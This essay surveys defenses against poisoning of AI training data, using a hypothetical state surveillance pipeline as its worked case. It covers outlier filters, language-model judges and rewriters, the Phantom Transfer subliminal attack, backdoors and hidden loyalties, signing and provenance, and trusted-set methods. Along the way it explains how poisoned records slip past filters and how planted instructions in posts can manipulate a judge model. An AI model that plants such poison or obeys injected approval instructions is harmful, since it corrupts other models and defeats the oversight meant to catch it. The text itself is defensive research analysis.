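The best filter scored 0.378, where a perfect filter would score 1. Its precision was 0.369 and its recall was 0.388, so it missed 61% of the poison. Five of the ten combinations caught none at all. Furukawa and Oprea also gave the outlier filters an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the records, the true share of poison, which a real operator wouldn't know. In several of their experiments, 50 poisoned records did about as much harm as larger numbers did, so the 60 or so that the best filter missed would probably have done similar harm.

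Furukawa and Oprea designed the poison to leak data and apparently didn't tune it against the filters. It still got through because it consisted of sensible, on-topic text. Outlier filters have also failed against Phantom Transfer, another attack on the training data of language models.

It is hard to say how much of the gap between 39% here and more than 95% for Telltale comes from the filters and how much from the poison. The text filters examine only the records, while Telltale tracks how a network learns from them. But Telltale's tests used backdoors, which teach a network something quite separate from its main task. The leaking attack teaches a language model to produce mathematics questions, which is close to what the unpoisoned data teach it. I expect this poison to be harder for any filter to separate from the rest of the data.

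### What a 5% threshold costs

In the worked case, 100 of the month's 100,000 new records are poisoned. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% always removes 5,000 records, but how many of the poisoned ones it catches depends on how unusual they rank. The second row below uses the recall of the best filter in Furukawa and Oprea's test. That filter flagged only 2% of the records, so a 5% cut might catch somewhat more of the poison.

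| How the score ranks the poison | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it at the top | 100 | 4,900 | 0 |
| 39% of it above the threshold | 39 | 4,961 | 61 |
| No better than chance | 5 | 4,995 | 95 |
| All of it below the threshold | 0 | 5,000 | 100 |

The filter has to catch at least 51 poisoned records, about ten times as many as it would catch by chance, to leave fewer than the 50 that might be enough for the German backdoor. It removes nearly the same number of clean records in every row, and it also removes them in months without an attack. Over a year, it removes about 60,000 of 1.2 million records.

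Outlier filters discard unusual records, which would include new slang, rare languages and the first signs of any change in how people behave. Li and colleagues warn that a filter may remove more from some sources than from others, changing the makeup of the remaining data. If a state is watching a linguistic minority, that minority's posts may well be the outliers, and the system would learn least about the people it is meant to watch. Koh and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that an attacker could place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean records.

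A fixed percentage can also be too small. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 posts carry the label "threatening" and that all 100 poisoned records are among them. A 5% cut within that class removes 50 records, so at least 50 poisoned ones remain even if the score ranks them perfectly. In tests by Li and colleagues, five attacks kept success rates of 59% to 100% after a fixed 5% cut, but all five rates fell to 3.2% or less when TraceGuard set the amount to remove. An adjustable cut can remove too much, though. Removing 20% of a clean, mixed collection would lose 20,000 records in a month when nobody had attacked.

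Telltale would discard far fewer clean records if its published rates held. With a false alarm rate of 0.61% and a detection rate of 96%, it would discard about 610 clean records and leave 4 poisoned ones in the data.

A pipeline with human reviewers can use a looser threshold, because they can read what the filter flags and restore the honest records. Reading 5,000 flagged posts would take about 18 hours at the 13 seconds per text that You and Lowd allowed their readers. If the filter had ranked the poison well, one flagged record in 50 would be poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample. But the reviewers would never see poison that an adaptive attacker had kept below the threshold.

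## Using language models to read, judge and rewrite the data

Unlike basic outlier filters, a language model can check whether a text makes sense. It can also read every record, so it is the closest automated substitute for a human reader. The operator can use it as a judge that flags suspicious records for deletion, or as a rewriter that rewords every record in the hope of removing whatever the attacker planted.

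### How a judge works

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage judge in *Phantom Transfer*. First, a model reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen records together and describes anything suspicious they have in common. It then uses that description to give a yes-or-no answer for each record in the dataset, one at a time. The first stage is meant to catch patterns that no single record reveals.

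They also built an informed judge, which skips the first stage and receives a full account of the attack, including its aim and the signs to look for. No real operator would have this account, but it helps estimate the best the model could do. If the informed judge can't find the poison, the same model is unlikely to find it without that knowledge.

The judge's setup can make a large difference. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a judge in *decentralized* training, in which many computers train one model together. The judge missed almost 86% of the poisoned text when it had to answer at once, but only 3.75% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

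### Poison that a judge can see

Draganov and colleagues first tested their judges on attacks from earlier research. The ordinary judge caught every poisoned record in a backdoor dataset whose trigger was a nonsense word. The informed judge caught all the poison in two datasets whose records look harmless but change a model's behavior more broadly. A filter that looked for unusually frequent words caught all the poison in one of those two datasets and none in the other, so reading for meaning caught poison that the word filter missed.

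Human readers in You and Lowd's study missed 22% of the inserted stock phrases, so a language model is probably at least as good as a person at spotting crude triggers, and it doesn't get tired.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The ordinary judge flagged 7.8% of a dataset with no poison in it. It also flagged 6% of the unpoisoned records in the backdoor dataset, which the researchers say were objectionable for other reasons. In the worked case of 100,000 monthly records, the operator would lose 6,000 to 7,800 clean records a month at these rates, more than with an outlier filter set to discard 5%. The informed judge flagged at most 0.07% of clean records in its tests, which suggests that most false alarms occur because the ordinary judge isn't told what to look for.

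It is cheaper to have the model read only a sample. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each training set on a five-point scale of concern. It identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, but as the poison became more diluted, a larger share of the conversations it rated most concerning were false alarms. In the worked case, where 0.1% of the data is poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain no poison about 90% of the time. The operator would have to let the model read everything, which is at least feasible for a program.

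### Judging the dataset as a whole

Some attacks use only records that are individually harmless. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that checking records one at a time can't reliably stop such attacks, because ordinary variation in wording can carry hidden information. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks, and their informed judge caught all 1,035 poisoned records in each with no false alarms. But the judge had been given the code that the attacks used, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover an unknown code.

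In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to do without that knowledge. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, which could choose which records to open and then gave the whole training job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of eight attacks and five harmless datasets. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 23.1% of the attacks when it could only look at the data. That rose to 56.2% when it also had summaries of the data, could question the model before and after training, and could run code.

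The auditor tended to miss attacks that poisoned 1% of the records, because it opened only a few of them. Egler and colleagues therefore had other copies of a model summarize every part of the dataset, and another copy combine the summaries into an overview that allowed the auditor to find the poison. Combining several audits also helped. A model that reviewed ten earlier audits detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%.

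These rates apply to whole datasets, so a false alarm would block an entire update rather than delete one record. At a 1% false alarm rate, a system that retrains monthly would lose about one update every eight years, which operators could accept. But the 1% figure comes from only 100 audits of harmless data, and a surveillance system's data might look more alarming than a set of cooking questions. A more serious weakness is that the audits missed 44% of attacks. Repeating the audit every month wouldn't necessarily fix this, because detection depended heavily on the type of attack, and an attack of a type the auditor detects poorly would probably pass again.

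### Rewriting every record

A rewriter doesn't have to decide which records are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested the idea on five backdoor attacks and four small language models. For each training record, their preferred method works as follows:

1. Search a collection of known-good texts for the three most similar to the record.
2. Give a language model the record, those three examples and an instruction to remove anything malicious.
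3. Train on the model's new version instead of the original.

Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting without the examples reduced this to 40–43%, depending on the instruction, and adding the examples reduced it to 30.7%. The average for individual models ranged from 16.5% to 44.6%, so the backdoors often still worked.

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the examples must help. It treats the rewriter as if it were guessing whether to write benign or malicious text. By Bayes' rule:

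odds of benign, with examples = [p(examples | benign) / p(examples | malicious)] × odds of benign, without examples

Because the examples come from a benign collection, the proof assumes that the fraction in brackets is greater than 1. The conclusion that the odds rise is correct under this assumption, but it follows almost directly from it. The proof doesn't establish how far the odds rise, and it doesn't cover poison whose text is already benign.

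Half of the 800 records in each backdoor dataset were poisoned, which made the experiments harsher than real conditions. But they were also easier in one way, because the triggers were fixed words and phrases and no attacker tried to make them survive rewriting.

The method also worked against poison that has no trigger and makes a model comply with harmful requests. In this test, 2% of the 5,000 records were poisoned. The four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests when undefended, and with 26% to 35% when trained on rewritten data. Rewriting brought one model almost back to its rate before the attack (30.7%, compared with 27.2%), but another, which had started at 2.1%, still complied with 33.4%. Plain paraphrasing did not reduce compliance in two of the models.

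Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Rewriting 800 records took 68 seconds on one graphics card, so 100,000 similar records would take about two and a half hours, and ten million about ten days. Rewriting a clean dataset also did not lower the average scores of models trained on it.

Rewriting would work less well for a surveillance system, though. A rewriter instructed to remove malicious content would remove the threats from threatening posts, which the system is supposed to learn from. Instructing it to preserve the meaning avoids this, but an attacker can then use part of the meaning, such as the topic, as the trigger. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a backdoor triggered by a particular topic still worked more than 99% of the time after language models had rewritten the poisoned examples. Rewriting the text also does not correct false labels.

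### Phantom Transfer

The hardest test of these defenses is an attack that leaves nothing visible in the data. It builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes the best-known example, in which researchers asked GPT-4.1 to produce sequences of numbers while expressing a love of owls. A second copy of GPT-4.1 trained on those numbers showed the same preference. The original effect mostly failed when the two models came from different families, which limited how useful it was to an attacker.

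The Phantom Transfer attack works across model families and with ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues gave a standard set of 52,000 questions and instructions to a model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The model wrote short answers, and the researchers removed any that revealed the preference. They then trained four other models on the remaining answers and asked each one, in 50 different ways, to name its favorite religion, leader, president or country.

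The table shows how often the models named the target, averaged over the four models and four targets.

| What happened to the data before training | Named the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean copy for comparison | 53% |
| Ordinary judge | 53% |
| Informed judge | 48% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 36% |
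| Clean data used instead | 0.25% |

Deleting records at random is very unlikely to strengthen an attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise, and the informed judge may have had no effect. Depending on the target, it caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned records, while the ordinary judge caught between 0.1% and 1.2%. One of the informed judge's few catches in the pro-UK data was "Charlotte Bronte", the correct answer to a question about who wrote *Jane Eyre*, and removing that record would not make a model safer.

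The paper's count of 11 defenses includes random deletion, which nobody would expect to work. The other five were tested on one model. Four were outlier filters, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, and the fifth was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. Even the classifier stopped only the pro-Stalin attack.

The judge's failure is somewhat circular, because the researchers had used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove revealing answers, so it was screening records it had already passed. A real attacker could filter poison the same way with any model sold to the public. But a much stronger judge, or one the attacker couldn't use, might catch more.

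### Who could carry it out

The attack's limits matter a great deal to an operator without reviewers. In the main tests, every record was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the share of poisoned records, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 records among 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 among 10,000. These experiments provide no evidence that 100 poisoned records among 100,000 would have any effect.

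The attack also doesn't work reliably on every target. A separate test used 30 public figures and Google's Gemma-3 27B, the largest model tried. For eight of the figures, the attack made the model name the chosen figure at least 20 percentage points more often. For half of the 30, the rate rose by four points or less, or not at all.

The people a surveillance system watches would therefore find this attack hard to use, because they write their own posts and those posts are a small part of the data. The threat comes from whoever supplies a model that writes a large share of the training data, such as synthetic examples, summaries or explanations. An operator that has dismissed its annotators is likely to rely more on such models. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related attack that used harmless-looking synthetic text to plant social stereotypes. The attack raised the share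 of answers that GPT-4o judged biased by 26 to 62 percentage points, depending on the stereotype. Scores on standard tests of ability typically moved by no more than 0.1 points, too little for a release rule to detect.

A rewriter can introduce the same problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models with a hidden preference for an animal paraphrased sentences faithfully, and a model trained on the paraphrases could acquire the preference even when the sentences criticized the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the basic result with paraphrases of the questions and answers that Draganov and colleagues started from. An operator who has every record rewritten therefore trusts the rewriter's maker with the entire dataset.

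Human reviewers might not have helped. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned records looked harmless but did not formally test whether other people could spot them. Many of the records are short, correct answers to simple questions, so a reader would seem to have little to object to. An operator who stopped using human reviewers would probably lose little protection against this particular attack.

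A later paper, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), describes a method that might improve automated reading. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages these over the dataset and compares the result with answers from a clean model. When a clean version of the model that wrote the poison was available, a word related to the hidden target was among the 20 closest candidates in almost every case. Results were worse, but still well above chance, when the operator didn't know which model had written the data. The tests used fully poisoned datasets with one target each, so it isn't known how much clean data could be mixed in before the method fails.

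### Asking the finished model

The operator can also question the model after training. Draganov and colleagues asked models simple questions about their preferences and loyalties, and GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged models with the plain pro-Reagan poison every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. At that rate, an operator who updates the model monthly would delay three or four good updates a year. GPT-5 also seldom identified what was wrong, and for two of the four poisoned models its explanations never mentioned Reagan.

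They then made a backdoored version, in which hints of Reagan in a question made the model favor Catholicism. They poisoned half of the training records. Direct questioning now flagged one model 80% of the time, but it flagged the other three at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a clean model. It never identified the problem as a backdoor. A question without the trigger doesn't set off the odd behavior. More elaborate automated audits of the trained models did no better.

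### Few records or inconspicuous ones

Phantom Transfer is nearly invisible but needs a large share of the data, whereas the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted needed only 250 documents, which any judge would notice. If every attack had to trade stealth against quantity, an operator could rely on a judge to catch the conspicuous poison and on the volume of clean data to dilute the rest.

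*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an intermediate case, poison written as ordinary prose, which common data-cleaning methods have more trouble removing. The attack worked when poison made up 0.1% of the text a model first learned from. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a collection of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), only 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger activated the backdoor. The gibberish attack had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, although the behavior it planted was simpler.

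The data-leaking attack by Furukawa and Oprea fits the trade-off between numbers and visibility least well, since its 100 records were both few and inconspicuous. Their language-model judge checked each record for relevance, safety and respect for privacy, and such records contain little that would fail those checks. The trade-off seems to be a real tendency, but an operator can't rely on it in every case.

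### Attacks on the judge

An attacker can include instructions in a public post telling the judge to approve it, and the judge may follow them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists maximum success rates of 73.8% against a small open model and 67.7% against a larger one from the same family. The judges in those tests were grading the quality of texts rather than screening training data. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, though they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

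The operator can screen posts for instructions before the judge sees them. Screening works less well when the attacker gives no instruction and instead includes words that the judge associates with a good record. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) found that a standard screening method generally didn't treat such words as manipulation. A version built to look for them removed nearly all direct attempts, but heavy cleaning can also damage honest text and cause new mistakes.

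According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the same judge model can be much easier or harder to manipulate depending on how the operator words its instructions. An operator could test several wordings against known attacks, but somebody has to run those tests and keep them up to date. Human reviewers have a clear advantage here because they will recognize a message to the judge in the middle of a post as an attack.

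### Whether a second judge helps

An obvious remedy is to use several judges and delete a record if any of them flags it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss a share m of the poison, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of poisoned records, and a record is removed if either judge flags it. Out of 100 poisoned records, 1 would get through on average if the judges' misses were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 5 or 6 if the correlation were 0.5. If both judges always missed the same records (ρ = 1), 10 would get through, so the second judge would catch nothing extra. The second judge would also add false alarms, except on clean records that both judges flag.

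Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design. That would favor choosing a second judge from a different developer, and not using the same kind of model to judge the data and to train on it, since text that misleads one model may well mislead others like it. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first paper tested models on multiple-choice questions, and the second tested them on judging which answer is better. Judging answers is closer to screening data, so changing providers may help less than an operator would hope.

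The operator also can't count on noticing these shared mistakes. One check is to ask the judges related questions and see whether the answers conflict, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when the judges are consistently wrong, because their answers don't contradict each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human raters. The human raters sometimes disagreed among themselves, so they weren't always right. But a second opinion is most useful from someone who makes different mistakes, and this evidence suggests that a person is more likely to do that than another model.

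## Restricting data to signed and trusted sources

An operator can check where each record came from and train only on records from approved sources, without judging their content. A program can run this check on ten million records a month, and the wording of a post will not influence it as it might influence a language-model judge. But the check only establishes that a record is what its source sent, and many of a surveillance system's sources are the people it monitors.

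### Following a record from camera to model

Suppose a street camera takes a picture that will go into next month's training data. Most of the steps below appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with two other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

1. Software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Recomputing the hash later shows whether the picture is still the same.
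2. The camera signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging it would take the secret key. A person who later crops or relabels the picture signs the new version.
3. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records who handled the picture and what they did. This gives the picture a chain of custody like the one police keep for physical evidence.
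4. Before training starts, a program checks the certificate of the database that holds the records. If the check fails, training stops.

If a check fails, the guidance calls for a full audit of the database to find out what changed. So even a mostly automatic defense needs someone available to investigate.

Signing and logging help most against insiders who add records after the review or change labels in bulk. If records are signed, such a change either breaks a signature or can be traced to whoever made it. An insider with a valid key can still do damage.

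### Data that change after someone has checked them

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for hashing. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs keep the curators from distributing the pictures. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address.

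Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. To test such an attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as obscene worked more than 90% of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already attacked two datasets this way and found none.

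Hashes stop this attack completely, but only if download programs check them. The curator publishes a hash of each original picture, and the program discards any picture that no longer matches. Six of the collections now come with hashes. Two older collections of faces already had them, but nearly all the download programs that other people had written for those collections ignored the hashes.

Requiring images to match their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. One collection from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched, so the requirement would discard 62% of the images still available. Most of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep these images, but attackers can make poisoned images that pass it.

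A state that collects its own pictures largely avoids this loss because it can hash and store each one on arrival. It still faces the problem when it buys data or builds on a model that someone else trained on web data.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Many training sets use copies of the site made at predictable times, so a false edit made just before a copy can survive in it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. One remedy is to hold each copy back for a day and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions caught in time from 50% to 90%. The delay helps only because people check the articles in the meantime, so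 an operator with no reviewers would learn little more about its data by holding them longer.

### Checking the training run

An insider could leave the approved data untouched and simply train the model on something else. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a test for this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. For each training step, the trainer declares which batch of records and which settings produced it. An auditor then starts from the same earlier version of the model, repeats the step for the last layers only, and compares the results:

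‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < δ

Here W is the parameters of those layers after the step, and δ is a threshold based on how much honest runs differ. A gap larger than δ means that the trainer used different data or settings, or secretly took extra steps. The check can be up to three times faster than the training step, and a program could do all of it.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For three of them, checking the final layer alone revealed a swap when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For the fourth, about 50% of the batch had to be poisoned unless the auditor checked a few more layers. The smallest share they tested is a hundred times the poison rate in the worked case, so an insider who swapped in a handful of records might go unnoticed. The method also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and they tested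 it only on fine-tuning.

If the declared data already contain poison, an honest trainer will pass the test and still build a poisoned model. The method checks that the model was trained on the approved dataset, but attackers in a surveillance system mostly act before the dataset is approved.

### A genuine record of a staged scene

According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, can't show on their own whether the content is true. A camera will put a valid signature on a picture of a staged robbery, correctly showing which camera took the picture and that nobody changed the file afterwards. Similarly, a platform can confirm that a post came from a certain account even when the account's owner wrote it to mislead the system.

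Signatures still make some attacks harder. Many published clean-label image attacks alter pixels in the file, which a person standing in front of a state's own camera can't do. That person needs something physical, like the sunglasses and earrings that researchers have used as triggers against face recognition. But someone who uploads a photograph can alter its pixels before anyone signs the file, and the writer of a post can do the same with its words.

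A system that tracks provenance can also limit how much each person contributes. If it accepts at most two records per account each month, an attacker needs 50 accounts to plant 100 records in a month. Where every account belongs to a verified person, the attacker must find 50 people willing to risk identification, or steal accounts. This limit may be the most useful part of provenance for a repressive state, since it doesn't require the filter to recognize the poison. It would do less to stop a movement with thousands of members.

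Carlini and colleagues and the NSA guidance both mention trusting a web picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. That rule suits pictures of landmarks, but most personal posts appear only once, and a coordinated group could easily repeat a post. A surveillance system that followed the rule might therefore discard the honest posts and keep the coordinated ones.

### Leaving out the watched population

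The state could exclude its likely attackers by refusing to train on anything they produce. This is practical for some tasks. The state can train a face matcher on photographs taken in government offices, and a license-plate reader on plates it issued. But a system meant to recognize dissent needs examples of how dissenters write, and officials can't supply convincing ones for long, because slang and code words change.

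Repression makes these examples scarce even without a deliberate boycott. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who expect punishment change what they say and do, so the data contain less useful information for training AI. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he says that more repression leads to less informative data and worse AI.

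In an essay on how authoritarianism could "poison" AI, Yang argues that changing the algorithms, the computing power or the volume of data is not enough to solve this problem. That seems right for opinions people have stopped expressing, because collecting more of their cautious posts won't reveal them. It seems less right for tasks that rely on data such as images of faces or records of driving, which people still produce when they stop discussing politics.

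Data from freer countries may fill part of the gap. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang wrote with a co-author, notes that data from democracies can be valuable to repressive AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, agrees that posts from X or Facebook might improve censorship systems, but adds that political discussion inside China often differs sharply in language and style from that on Western platforms. Using foreign posts would also expose the data to attackers again, because exiles and foreign opponents can write freely on those platforms and the state can't limit them to verified accounts.

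An operator that excludes the watched population therefore deliberately creates for itself the shortage that Yang describes. It would be safer from poisoning but worse at its job, most of all in tasks that rely heavily on what people choose to say.

### Defenses that start from a trusted set

A compromise is to keep the untrusted data and compare it with a trusted set, a small collection of records the operator believes are clean. Many published defenses require such a set. Zeng and colleagues put some bad records into the trusted sets of five of these defenses.

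| Defense | What the score measures | Trusted set clean | Bad records added | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones (guessing scores 50%) | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate after repair | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate after repair | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
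| MW-Net | Accuracy of a model trained on partly false labels | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image reduced the frequency detector's catch to 3.11% of the poison, while flagging images by coin toss would have caught half. Presumably the detector learned from that image to treat the trigger as normal. This result covers one kind of attack on small images, and not all the other defenses failed so badly. MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted set had false labels, but it still did better than no defense, which scored 69.99%. However, an operator can't assume that its own defense will be one of the more robust ones.

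Getting a fully clean trusted set is harder than it sounds. Suppose again that 1,000 of the month's posts carry the label "threatening" and all 100 poisoned records are among them. The operator needs 50 of these posts for its trusted set. If it picks at random, then:

chance that all 50 are clean ≈ 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

If a reviewer with the error rates of Zeng's annotators screened the posts first, the chance of getting 50 clean records in a row would rise to about 60% if the attacker had flipped labels, but would stay below 1% if the attacker had altered only the content. Those error rates come from reviewing images. Reviewers may do better with text, but they would have to do much better to make 50 clean records in a row likely.

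### Finding clean records automatically

Zeng and colleagues built Meta-Sift to choose the trusted set without people. It assumes that poisoned records differ from clean ones in some way, so that a model trained only on clean data will make large errors on the poison. The program therefore looks for the split of the dataset that makes this error as large as possible:

choose B to maximize the loss of θ(B) on all records outside B

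B is the part of the data used for training, and θ(B) is the model that results. Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

1. It trains a model briefly on the whole dataset.
2. A second, very small network gives each record a weight between 0 and 1, based on how badly the model fits it.
3. The program updates the model on the weighted records, then adjusts the weights so that records with low weight are the ones the model fits badly. It repeats this, batch by batch, through the dataset.
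4. It does all of this several times and scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image. It then averages the weights and keeps the highest-ranked images in each class.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of 12 attacks, and none were poisoned. It also selected no poisoned images from three small parts of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Five older methods, including spectral signatures, often did worse than choosing images at random. Each selection on CIFAR-10 took about eight minutes of computing.

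The selected images also worked as a trusted set. When the frequency detector used them against one standard backdoor, it caught 88.54% of the poisoned images, almost the same as with a set known to be clean (89.27%). It caught 44.88% with a random selection from the poisoned data.

Unlike many filters, Meta-Sift has been tested against attackers with full knowledge of it. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisoned images to raise the weights Meta-Sift gave them. The weights rose, but no poisoned image reached the top 1,000. A method that keeps only its highest-ranked records is hard to beat because the poison has to look cleaner than most clean data. However, the researchers tested only their own attacks and left open whether someone could design a better one.

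Meta-Sift is much less useful as a filter. It can reliably identify only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is too little to train a good model on. When Han and colleagues instead discarded the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average. The operator therefore still needs a second defense that uses the trusted set, and that defense may have its own weaknesses.

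Another reason for caution with public posts is that Meta-Sift was tested only on images. Its assumption may also fail for poison that closely resembles clean data, such as Furukawa and Oprea's data-leaking records. The method probably favors typical records, so a defense that relies on its trusted set could share the outlier filters' bias against a minority's posts.

### Starting from two confirmed poisons

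Han and colleagues argue that an operator learns more from a few records known to be poisoned than from a large set presumed clean. Their method, SAGE, needed only 22 verified images in its main tests: 20 clean ones, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two poisoned ones.

A neural network first turns every image into a list of numbers, placing similar images close together. The network learns to do this from a separate collection, so the poison can't affect it. SAGE then gives each unverified image i a score:

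poison score = Σ e^(τ·s(i,j)) × g_j / Σ e^(τ·s(i,j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. The term s(i,j) is the similarity between images i and j, g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and a larger τ gives more influence to the closest matches. The score is a weighted share of poisoned images among the verified images most like image i, and SAGE discards image i if the score is at least 0.5.

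Each targeted attack in the tests used 500 poisoned images among 50,000 to try to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting and discarded no more than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, down from as much as 100%. If the same rates held in the worked case, about 4 poisoned records would remain and the operator would lose roughly 550 to 1,000 clean ones.

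SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half the poison, although the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoors worked about 90% of the time or more before cleaning and between 13% and 46% of the time afterward.

SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random, compared with about 200 when they took equal numbers from each class. It also needed around five confirmed poisons to find most of the rest.

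The evaluation of SAGE didn't include adaptive attackers. SAGE's main weakness is that it relies on poisoned records resembling one another. An attacker could make them more varied, which would probably weaken the attack but might also make the two confirmed examples less useful for finding the others. The evaluation also didn't include cases where one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, the mistake that made the frequency detector fail.

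The larger problem for an operator without reviewers is finding the first two confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues assign this job to a "forensic expert". In their data, where 1% of the images were poisoned, an expert checking images at random would look at about 200 to find two poisoned ones. In the worked case, the expert would look at about 2,000, which would take 33 hours at a minute each, assuming the expert recognizes both poisoned images.

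Without any confirmed poison, every g_j in the formula is 0, so every score is 0 and SAGE discards nothing. A program could supply the verdicts instead of a person, but if it could recognize this poison reliably, the operator would hardly need SAGE. SAGE reduces the human work from reading everything to confirming a few dozen records, but somebody has to repeat that work whenever the attackers change their method.

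### When most of the data may be false

The methods described so far work best when poison is a small minority of the data. Within a small class or a single source, it may not be. If 900 honest posts a month belong in the "threatening" class and a campaign plants 1,500 false ones there, most of the class is poison, even though the planted posts are only 1.5% of the month's data.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what can be learned when a fraction α of the data is honest and the rest could be anything. If α is one half or less, no method can always find the right answer. For example, if half the records suggest an average risk score of 20 and the other half, with the same spread, suggest 80, nothing in the data shows which half is honest.

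A program can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If an attacker's records resemble the honest ones, they can shift the result only a little. If they differ enough to shift it a lot, they form a separate group, which the program can treat as another candidate answer. The list therefore doesn't have to grow with the amount of data. Its length depends mainly on 1/α, where α is the fraction of records that are honest, so if a tenth of the records are honest, the list might contain about ten answers.

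A few verified records then settle which answer to use, because the wrong candidates fit them badly. Charikar and colleagues expect the number needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length:

verified records needed ≈ a constant × log(number of candidates)

Doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of records to verify, so in principle an operator could tolerate a large amount of false data with very little human checking. This is the strongest theoretical case for replacing a large staff of reviewers with a small one.

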